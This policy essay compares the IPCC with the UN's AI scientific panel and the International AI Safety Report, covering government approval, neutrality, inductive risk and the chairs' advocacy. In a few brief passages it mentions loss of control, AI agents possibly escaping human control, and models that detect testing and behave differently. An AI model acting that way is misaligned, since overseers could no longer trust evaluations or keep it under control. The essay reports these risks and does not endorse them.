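At the IPCC, a government could object to a sentence in writing and again at the approval session, where nobody votes. The chair might send its delegates to a huddle with the authors. The authors could refuse to say that methods "are improving" if their chapter contained no evidence of it, but they might accept a longer sentence, for example that reliable methods are lacking although research is advancing. If the two sides still disagreed, the session could record the objection in a footnote or drop the sentence, leaving the point only in the chapter.

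The present procedure produces the clearest sentence, but no government has agreed to its wording. The IPCC's procedure would probably produce a clumsier sentence, but the government that objected would have accepted it in front of the other governments. Readers of the Council's footnote would at least learn which government disagreed and, if it gave a reason, why.

### Two reports with different jobs

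An earlier paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), proposed giving governments a large role in one report and almost none in another. It drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. Robert Trager helped write both this paper and the Advisory Council proposal.

Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body can be inclusive, fast and scientifically rigorous. Including more governments means covering more topics, which gives them more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high but excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended that the UN produce a broad report with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC, while independent scientists wrote a narrower one on the risks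 of advanced AI. The scientists could attempt forecasts, which governments would probably dispute.

The present arrangement matches their plan in some respects:

| | Recommended in 2024 | Present arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **UN report** | | |
| Subject | A wide range of AI risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Role of governments | Produce the report together with scientists | Appoint the panel, with no say over the text |
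| Frequency | Every few years | Every year |
| **Independent report** | | |
| Subject | Risks of advanced AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments | Limited, such as endorsing the questions | Nominees comment on drafts |
| Frequency | At least every year | Every year, with shorter updates |
| Host | A permanent international organisation | The UK, for the time being |

The two reports now divide the subject roughly as proposed, but scientists control both. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to gain the political benefits of the UN's universal membership.

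Dilution has not been the problem so far. Tucker and colleagues instead complained that the Preliminary Report gives prominence to catastrophic risk and treats the harms of existing systems thinly. The panel then devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, a central subject of the AI Safety Report. The warning about political benefits looks better founded, since no government has committed itself to the panel's findings.

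Pouget and colleagues also wanted the two reports to stay in contact without depending on each other. They suggested sharing experts, among other methods, and Bengio's leadership of both goes further than most such arrangements. They warned the UN against using the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries that had no part in that report might then reject the UN's as well. The UN AI Panel has other sources, but it cites the AI Safety Report often enough to make the warning relevant.

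### Agreement among researchers

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, would have AI researchers start building consensus through NeurIPS, their leading conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2025 AI Safety Report, considers that report the best available synthesis of the evidence but thinks forming a consensus is a separate job. A synthesis can describe where experts already agree, but someone else has to bring together those who disagree and find out whether they could agree on more.

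Bommasani thinks the international AI summits are too political for this. In 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris told one summit that the United States wanted to address the full spectrum of AI risk. Two years later, Vice President JD Vance told another that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS set up a working group that meets throughout the year, and invite papers that survey expert opinion or examine why studies conflict. NeurIPS could also hold debates, and survey researchers before and after the conference. Early topics would be technical, such as which tests of AI models regulators can trust. EU law requires some developers to use tests that reflect the "state of the art", but experts have not agreed on which tests qualify. Another is whether a threshold for the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models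 to regulate. Some researchers defend such thresholds if governments design them well, while others consider computing power a poor proxy for risk.

Regular surveys would show how many experts hold each view, which the AI Safety Report does not. Bommasani also reasonably answers people who think AI researchers are too divided to seek consensus by pointing out that climate scientists disagreed strongly too, and reached consensus only after sustained effort.

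The conference's ties to industry are a bigger difficulty. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies provide much of its funding and are well represented among its attendees and leaders, but believes it can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. Peer review is easier because an editor can usually find a reviewer with no stake in a particular paper, whereas many attendees would have a stake in a regulatory threshold. A conference of AI researchers also has no special authority on jobs or schools, and it gives no voice to governments of countries with few AI researchers. The UN AI Panel could use the survey results as evidence, but the survey would not replace the panel.

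### What approval could add

The World Economic Forum has counted 118 countries that belong to no significant international initiative on AI governance and only seven that belong to all of them, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Government approval would give many of those 118 a say they don't have now. A delegate could ask why a summary had a page on biological weapons but only one line on the cost of computing power. Delegates would also hear the evidence from the people who assessed it. Pouget and colleagues value this because the same officials often help make AI policy elsewhere.

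Taking part in the approval process would not give governments technical expertise, however. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the specialists to evaluate the most advanced models. Their delegates would struggle to challenge a sentence about how developers test a model, while the United States and China could send people who run such tests professionally.

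Supporters also hope that approval would stop governments from disowning the findings, but the record of other assessments is mixed. Velasco and colleagues describe a study of agricultural knowledge in which more than 400 experts took part between 2005 and 2008. The experts criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment, even though the organisers had asked governments to approve its summary. An approval stage therefore does not guarantee that the countries with the most at stake will accept the result.

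### Delay, vetoes and low estimates

The IPCC's approval sessions last a week or two, but governments would also need time to read a draft first. The IPCC allows at least eight weeks for comments. With a two-week session, that would take up ten weeks of an annual report's schedule, not counting time for revisions. The UN AI Panel had only about three months for its whole Preliminary Report.

AEI argues that international bodies that seek consensus among their members cannot keep up with a technology that changes as quickly as AI. This is a better argument against adding an approval stage than against the current panel, whose scientists don't have to wait for governments to agree. Morse and colleagues would partly avoid the problem by letting working groups publish urgent reports without the Council's approval. Governments would then have approved the slow annual report but not the reports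 they most needed in a crisis.

Under a consensus rule, the countries that host the leading developers could also block findings about their own companies. The United States has already voted against appointing the UN AI Panel, and China would have the same power to obstruct. A two-thirds vote removes the veto but defeats much of the purpose of approval, which is to commit governments to the findings, because a government that loses the vote has made no commitment. If the Council had divided as the General Assembly did in February 2026, the United States would have lost heavily and could have dismissed the report as other countries' work. Morse and colleagues want a norm that the leading AI countries always have seats, because the panel would lose credibility without them, but that norm could not make those countries attend.

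Governments might also push the findings towards reassurance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify AI risks. Participants liked that the IPCC compares results from independently built models. But they noted that its consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments with an interest in low estimates, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar AI body to face the same kind of pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks.

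Such pressure would be especially harmful if the estimates were already too low, and they may well be. A risk model covers only the scenarios its builders include. If it covers three of the ten ways criminals could use AI to attack a power grid, it will probably understate the total risk. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the risk.

Scientists would also find it hard to defend their estimates against a determined delegate, because there has been no AI catastrophe to check them against. If a delegate proposed halving a figure, the scientists could explain their reasoning but could not prove the delegate wrong.

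The workshop's remarks about the IPCC are brief and come from experts on AI risk, not from a study of approval sessions. A government could also press for alarming language, for example about a rival's AI companies. The two sides would then probably settle on a vague sentence, which would be little use to policymakers.

For now, the case against full government approval is stronger. The greatest benefit of full approval would be a shared commitment from the countries that build the most advanced AI, but the current US government would not put its name to the AI Safety Report. Even critics who want the UN AI Panel to be more accountable have not asked for full approval. Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem".

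### Smaller changes

Governments could approve the questions a report addresses and leave the answers to the scientists. Pouget and colleagues suggested this for the independent report, and it could work for the UN AI Panel too. Governments could agree at each Global Dialogue on the questions for the following year's report, so the discussion would not delay the drafting. This would also partly address Tucker and colleagues' objection that the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its topics.

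Governments could use the list to keep out awkward subjects, as some have tried to do with IPCC outlines. Allowing them to add questions but not remove any would prevent most of this, though it would probably make the reports longer. The panel should also stay free to choose the topics of its thematic briefs, because governments can't foresee events such as security breaches when they agree on the list.

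Governments could also comment on drafts without approving them, as they do for the UN's committee on atomic radiation. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the committee's model would suit AI, partly because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids discussing the technology's economic benefits. But an AI panel could copy only its review of drafts. If the UN AI Panel published the comments and its replies, a government that wanted "are lacking" changed to "are improving" would have to give its reasons in public, and the scientists would have to answer them. Small ministries would need help to take part, perhaps through regional briefings where officials could raise objections in person.

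A standing rule on dissent would take even less time. The UK government's 2024 rules let government nominees record a differing view in the AI Safety Report, and Morse and colleagues would give every government on the Council the same right. They would also let an industry council and a civil society council each add footnotes if its members agreed unanimously. For the UN AI Panel, the most useful rule would let any of the 40 members add a short dissent that cites evidence. Government objections could go in a separate annex so that readers don't mistake diplomatic objections for scientific ones.

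The General Assembly could also pass a resolution acknowledging each annual report, as it does for the radiation committee. The resolution would commit governments to little, and they might spend days arguing over whether to "welcome" the report or "note" it. But it would give governments that reject the findings a chance to say so on the record after publication, when they could no longer change the report.

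The panel could start publishing the comments it receives on drafts and adopt a rule on dissent without asking governments. It has little time before what the UN calls its first comprehensive report is due at the Global Dialogue on 3 May 2027. To give governments eight weeks to comment and the authors a month to respond, the panel would need a full draft by early February. A formal role for governments in setting the questions would probably have to wait for the General Assembly's review later that year.

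## Can an AI assessment claim to be as neutral as the IPCC?

Publishing comments and dissents would make the AI reports more open, but an open process can still favour one side. The IPCC calls its work neutral, and both AI bodies make similar claims. Whether those claims are true depends largely on what "neutral" means.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

When the organisers of an assessment call it neutral, they may mean only that the authors recommend no policies. They may also mean that nobody with a stake in the result influenced the text, or that the authors treated competing views fairly. The strongest claim is that the authors made no value judgements, so a team with different moral or political views would have written the same report from the same evidence.

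A report can pass one of these tests and fail another. An oil company could commission a report that recommends nothing, and a scientist with no financial interests could still ignore a rival's findings.

The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", in a passage Mahony quotes in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*. This is mainly a promise not to recommend policies. In the same passage, the IPCC promises "balanced" information but not independence from governments, whose endorsement it treats as a sign of the reports' authority.

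Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the AI Safety Report is to be "neutral on policy issues" and make no recommendations. Its writers must also evaluate evidence "with objectivity and impartiality". The 2026 edition also claims independence, on the grounds that its writers control the content.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the boldest claim to neutrality. It says that it has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", which could be taken to mean that its members make no value judgements. It defines a balanced analysis as one "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a narrow kind of balance, since someone who thinks the main problem with AI is the power of a few companies may be neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the technology.

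| Meaning of "neutral" | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors recommend no policies | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Nobody with a stake influenced the text | Not claimed, as governments approve the summaries | Claimed | Claimed |
| Authors treat competing views fairly | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed, mainly as balance between optimism and pessimism |
| Authors make no value judgements | Not claimed outright | Not claimed outright | Implied by "non-political" |

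Even the promise to recommend nothing is hard to keep. The UN panel's Preliminary Report notes that AI systems reflect only a limited range of the world's languages and cultures, then says, "Proactive investment is needed." It also suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. Bengio and colleagues are more careful, but they too write that people must manage AI's risks effectively to realise its full potential. Few governments would object to any of this, and in practice a "non-prescriptive" report seems free to give advice that is vague or popular enough.

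### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can advise governments without making value judgements. One argument that they can't concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner set out the argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas revived it in 2000. Evidence rarely proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

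Douglas used the example of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A government may shut down harmless and useful businesses if scientists wrongly conclude that low doses cause cancer, but people may become ill if scientists wrongly conclude that low doses are safe. Data on dioxins cannot show which mistake is worse.

People writing an AI report face the same choice when they decide whether to warn that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose they think a false warning would do 1 unit of harm, by delaying a useful product, and false reassurance would do 9. If *p* is the probability that the model really helps, the expected harm is 1 × (1 − *p*) from a warning and 9 × *p* from reassurance, so a warning does less expected harm when *p* is above 10%. Writers who thought the two mistakes equally bad would warn only if *p* were above 50%. If *p* were between 10% and 50%, the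 two groups would make opposite decisions even if they agreed on the results of every experiment.

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the ideal of value-free advice, arguing that scientists do not have to choose between "the model helps" and "the model does not help". They can give a range, say that something is possible, or state the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. Enough hedging can make a statement as certain as "coal burns". Politicians can then decide how much risk to accept, which in a democracy is their job and not the scientists'. Betz's main example was the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, under which authors make more precise statements only as their understanding improves.

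Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, find this unconvincing because very few useful statements about climate or vaccines are as certain as "coal burns". A forecast that the average temperature will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century would be safe but useless. Douglas had already pointed out that scientists also have to decide whether their estimate of the uncertainty is good enough, and that they could be wrong about that too.

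*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position, arguing that scientists can leave value judgements to others if their methods add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they say. It concludes that climate science doesn't meet these conditions. AI research probably doesn't either, since a company that dislikes a finding can easily quote its caveats and leave out its warning.

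There are still good reasons to hedge. Ward and Creel defend many hedges because governments use scientific claims to justify laws that everyone must obey, so those claims should rest on standards that citizens share. A hedge can show that a claim rests on a disputed standard. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, even if they cannot exclude it. An assessment team could realistically do this.

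Climate scientists seem less troubled by the philosophers' objections. Gundersen interviewed IPCC authors for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they subscribed to the value-free ideal, although it sometimes conflicted with their other aims.

In 2017, Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown called the IPCC's claim to policy neutrality extremely misleading. Drawing on their work, Mahony writes that the IPCC "won't tell you what to do, just that something needs to be ...". A government that wants to do nothing will not regard that message as neutral. Information is relevant to a decision because it makes some choices look better than others, so a useful assessment cannot leave every policy looking equally attractive. Havstad and Brown looked for a meaning of neutrality that would fit what the IPCC does, and did not want it to drop the idea altogether.

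### Carbon removal in IPCC scenarios

The IPCC's claim to neutrality began partly as a political settlement. During the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, one of its working groups discussed what a climate treaty might contain. Developing countries, which had few scientists in the IPCC, did not want it to become the main place for working out climate policy. In 1990 a separate committee of governments took over the treaty negotiations, and the IPCC presented itself more firmly as a scientific body.

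Governments have disagreed ever since about where science ends and policy begins. In 2001 IPCC authors published the "burning embers" diagram, which used colour to show how different risks grow as the world warms. A reviewer for the US government thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while others thought it was too cautious about when dangerous effects might start. Mahony recounts that when governments met in 2014 to approve a summary containing a later version of the diagram, the UK proposed deleting some dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral".

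A less visible dispute concerned carbon removal. Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, describe how the IPCC decided in 2006 to let outside modellers write emissions scenarios because it wanted to assess knowledge rather than produce it. An expert meeting in 2007 still had to help choose a small set of pathways for climate modellers to use.

The argument was over whether the lowest pathway should have greenhouse gases trapping an extra 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre in 2100. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, so it hardly represented the published research. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others replied that leaving it out would be "policy prescriptive", because scientists would not assess that future or the policies that might lead to it.

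The IPCC had a committee check whether the 2.6 pathway was technically sound, and modelling teams produced four more versions of it. All of them relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means growing crops that absorb carbon dioxide, burning them for energy, and burying the carbon dioxide this releases. Nobody had tried BECCS at anything like the scale in the models. The committee acknowledged that the assumptions would be "very challenging to achieve" but found the modelling sound, and the 2.6 pathway went into the set of pathways.

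Either decision would have helped one side of a political argument. Leaving out the lower pathway would have made strict limits on warming look less achievable, while including it made them look achievable even if governments cut emissions slowly and removed the carbon later. Kevin Anderson and Oliver Geden criticised the scenarios, arguing that modellers were telling policymakers what they wanted to hear. Since 2015, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) has appeared increasingly often in national plans and scenarios. The models may not have caused this, since governments with strict targets would have looked for ways to meet them anyway. But *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), which Geden co-wrote, describes the IPCC as neutral in principle but able to make a course of action seem legitimate.

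Throughout this episode, the IPCC kept its promise to recommend nothing, but the earlier choice of which futures to model had involved value judgements.

*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) develops Edenhofer's comparison of scientists with mapmakers. It accepts that value-neutral policy recommendations are impossible, and proposes that authors map each policy route together with its side effects. This is more honest than presenting one route as the scientific answer, but authors can map only the routes that someone has modelled. Mahony points out that growth is the default goal in the main economic models, and modellers have only recently begun to explore scenarios that question it.

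### What the AI reports leave out

The AI bodies make similar judgements when they choose their subjects. The 2026 AI Safety Report, for example, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" and left subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impacts to the UN panel and others. Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose this scope because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because the Bletchley Declaration had singled out risks at the frontier of AI.

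These are sensible reasons to limit the report's scope, but the Bletchley Declaration also mentioned fairness, human rights and privacy, so the team chose which part of it to follow. The handover to the UN was also optimistic, because the AI Safety Report came out nine days before the UN panel had any members. The panel's Preliminary Report did later cover discrimination and environmental effects.

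A critic could also object that the title is misleading, because a minister who finds nothing about a biased hiring system in the *International AI Safety Report* may conclude that bias is not a safety problem, though the people that system rejected would disagree. Evidence alone cannot settle whether an uncertain catastrophe deserves more space than a smaller harm that is already happening. The 2026 edition does still cover several present harms, including scams, sexual images made without consent, and effects on jobs.

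The IPCC makes the same kind of choice, but its member governments agree on the outline. The choice still involves values, but the public can hold those governments, rather than the authors, responsible for it. For the AI Safety Report, the Chair is responsible.

Governments themselves limited the UN panel to non-military AI, which is a large restriction on its scope. The UN discusses autonomous weapons in other talks, and the resolution would probably have been much harder to agree if it had invited scientists to examine military uses. But AI does not divide neatly into civilian and military systems. The same model can find a security flaw for a hospital or for an enemy's cyber command. If the panel weighs AI's benefits against its risks without counting military uses, it leaves out some of the most dangerous applications. Its members cannot change the mandate, but they could repeat the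 limit wherever they give an overall judgement.

The members do control the emphasis within that limit. The panel says it covers only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and choosing these means deciding whose problems come first.

### The "evidence dilemma"

Both AI bodies say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". According to Bengio and colleagues, governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel's executive summary describes only the danger of waiting, which is that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it. A reader of that summary would find it harder to see why a reasonable government might hold off.

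The dilemma is real for some risks, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. It is closely related to inductive risk, and governments now have to decide how much evidence to require. Climate economists face a similar problem with catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) examines how they should represent such possibilities, as both an ethical and a technical question. Martin Weitzman, one of those economists, argued that the whole analysis should be built around avoiding catastrophe.

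The best objection to the phrase is that many AI harms involve no such dilemma. The UN panel itself reports that sexual images made with AI circulate widely and mostly target women. Governments already have evidence of that harm and now need to decide who is liable, pay for enforcement and perhaps confront some companies. Treating missing evidence as the main obstacle gives them an excuse to delay action on problems that researchers have already documented. The reports could avoid this by specifying which risks the dilemma applies to.

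### A definition without developers

Even the definition of AI can favour one side. In its Preliminary Report, the UN panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and says that modern systems learn from "experience represented by data". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this description leaves out the people who build the systems.

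Salvaggio traces the change through earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed to operate", which implies that a developer chose the autonomy. The UN panel's version omits that phrase and any mention of objectives. Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will overlook who is responsible, and argues that the panel became political while trying to appear neutral.

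The panel defines AI broadly because it calls AI a "moving target", a term that has covered very different technologies over the decades. A description of what the systems do should last longer than a description of how one generation of developers builds them. The panel does address developers elsewhere, writing that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which it names "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of harm.

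Salvaggio is right about the definition but overstates its effect on the report. Still, definitions do get copied, and a lawyer drafting a statute may copy this one without reading the passage on private firms. The panel could fix the definition with one sentence saying that people design AI systems, train them and decide where to use them. That would be true of every technology the panel means, and no government or company could call it a policy recommendation.

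### Bengio's two chairs and public positions

Bengio influences many of these choices through his positions at both AI bodies. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI. Both the 2026 edition and the members page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI list this role. A finding that AI agents may escape human control helps LawZero make the case for its work. Other contributors have a similar professional stake, but only Bengio helps lead both assessments.

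Bengio has also taken sides on policy. In March 2023, before he chaired either body, he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. While chairing the AI Safety Report, he supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models that the governor vetoed in 2024. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Maria Ressa, his co-chair on the UN panel, announced at the UN in September 2025 a call for international "red lines" on AI, which Bengio signed.

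The IPCC has stricter expectations. In 2009 its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, said that as chair he could not take a position on a proposed limit on atmospheric carbon dioxide, but that he supported it "as a human being". The InterAcademy Council's review the following year noted criticism of IPCC leaders for seeming to promote particular policies. It warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility, and advised leaders to stay within the content of the reports when discussing them. In *IPCC report card*, the climate scientist Gavin (2010) thought the review mostly sensible, including its proposal for a new communications strategy. The IPCC now expects its spokespeople to "refrain from public statements that could be interpreted as advocacy".

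An IPCC chair who followed that advice would not sign a call to ban a technology. The UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report do not limit what the Chair may say in public.

There is still a strong case for letting eminent scientists speak. People who have studied a danger for years usually form opinions about it, and a rule of silence would hide those opinions without removing them. Readers can at least allow for a view they know about. Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer, campaigned in the 1970s against the chemicals responsible. He would not have shown more scientific integrity by saying nothing about what to do. Rowland was right, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the research.

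Governments also knew what they were getting. Bengio and Ressa had both taken public positions before the General Assembly appointed them.

Rules against advocacy can also benefit people with interests of their own. Robert Watson, who chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, spoke bluntly about the need to act on climate change. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. The next year the United States backed Pachauri, who won the election. Whether or not the memo affected the outcome, a complaint about a scientist's neutrality may come from someone who dislikes the findings.

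Salvaggio criticizes Bengio from the other direction, seeing his concern with existential risk in the UN panel's definition of AI and arguing that such warnings work as free advertising for the companies. The panel does not say who drafted the definition, and its 40 members agreed on the report together. Bengio has also called for a ban on the product that several of these companies are trying to build, which makes his warnings an unlikely form of advertising, though warnings about powerful AI may well impress some investors.

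A bigger concern is that the 2024 rules gave Bengio, who has campaigned on loss of control, a final say over the AI Safety Report's wording that no IPCC chair has over a summary. The report has treated the dispute over loss of control fairly, and there is little sign that his views have distorted it, but readers should not have to rely on his restraint. He could let a colleague who has not campaigned on the subject make the final decision on passages about it. When either post next falls vacant, the organisers could also choose someone who does not hold the other.

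### Why the evidence on AI is harder to assess

Climate scientists have some advantages that AI researchers lack. Thermometer records good enough to estimate the average global temperature go back to about 1850, and ice cores preserve samples of air from hundreds of thousands of years ago. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. Modelling groups in many countries base their models on the same physical laws and compare their results.

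Almost any competent team, whatever its politics, would reach the same conclusion about whether greenhouse gases warm the planet. When the evidence is that strong, the authors' values have little room to affect a conclusion. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* describes a considerable debate about how well the evidence confirms climate models and what they can predict.

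AI researchers study systems that may be out of date before the next report. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, according to the UN panel. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, researchers can no longer use the test to tell which model is better and need a new one. Changing tests makes it difficult to compare results over long periods in the way climate scientists compare temperatures.

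A high score can also mislead, because models sometimes memorise answers from their training data, and some can detect when researchers are testing them and may behave differently. Climate scientists don't face the second problem, because measuring the atmosphere doesn't change how it behaves.

AI researchers also lack a shared theory comparable to the physics of the greenhouse effect. They can predict fairly well how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as developers add data and computing power. They are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear, or whether a more capable model will follow instructions. Companies hold much of the evidence that could help, and they produced 91% of the notable AI models released in 2025, according to the UN panel. Climate scientists can usually download the data behind a temperature series they doubt, whereas outsiders can test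 a closed AI model's answers but need the developer's permission to examine its internal workings.

AI research has some advantages over climate research. A researcher can give an AI model the same task a thousand times and change one detail, whereas nobody can rerun the twentieth century with lower emissions. If a model's developer has released it for download, anyone with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on it. AI forecasts also fail quickly enough for the same authors to learn from them, as happened with the FrontierMath test. These advantages are greatest for questions about what an existing model does in a given situation, and much smaller for questions about future systems or effects on whole societies.

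An AI assessment is closer to the IPCC's scenarios for cutting emissions than to its measurements of warming. Anyone writing about what AI will be like in 2030 has to make assumptions about technology, investment and government policy, much as climate modellers did about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). The AI bodies can fairly claim to follow the IPCC in recommending no policies. They have a weaker claim to the confidence people place in the IPCC's physical science, because more of their conclusions depend on how much evidence their authors decided to require.

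For a disputed risk such as loss of control, authors could state what evidence persuaded them to include it, what would persuade them to drop it, and whether they worried more about a false alarm or a missed danger. A reader with different priorities could then accept the evidence but draw another conclusion.
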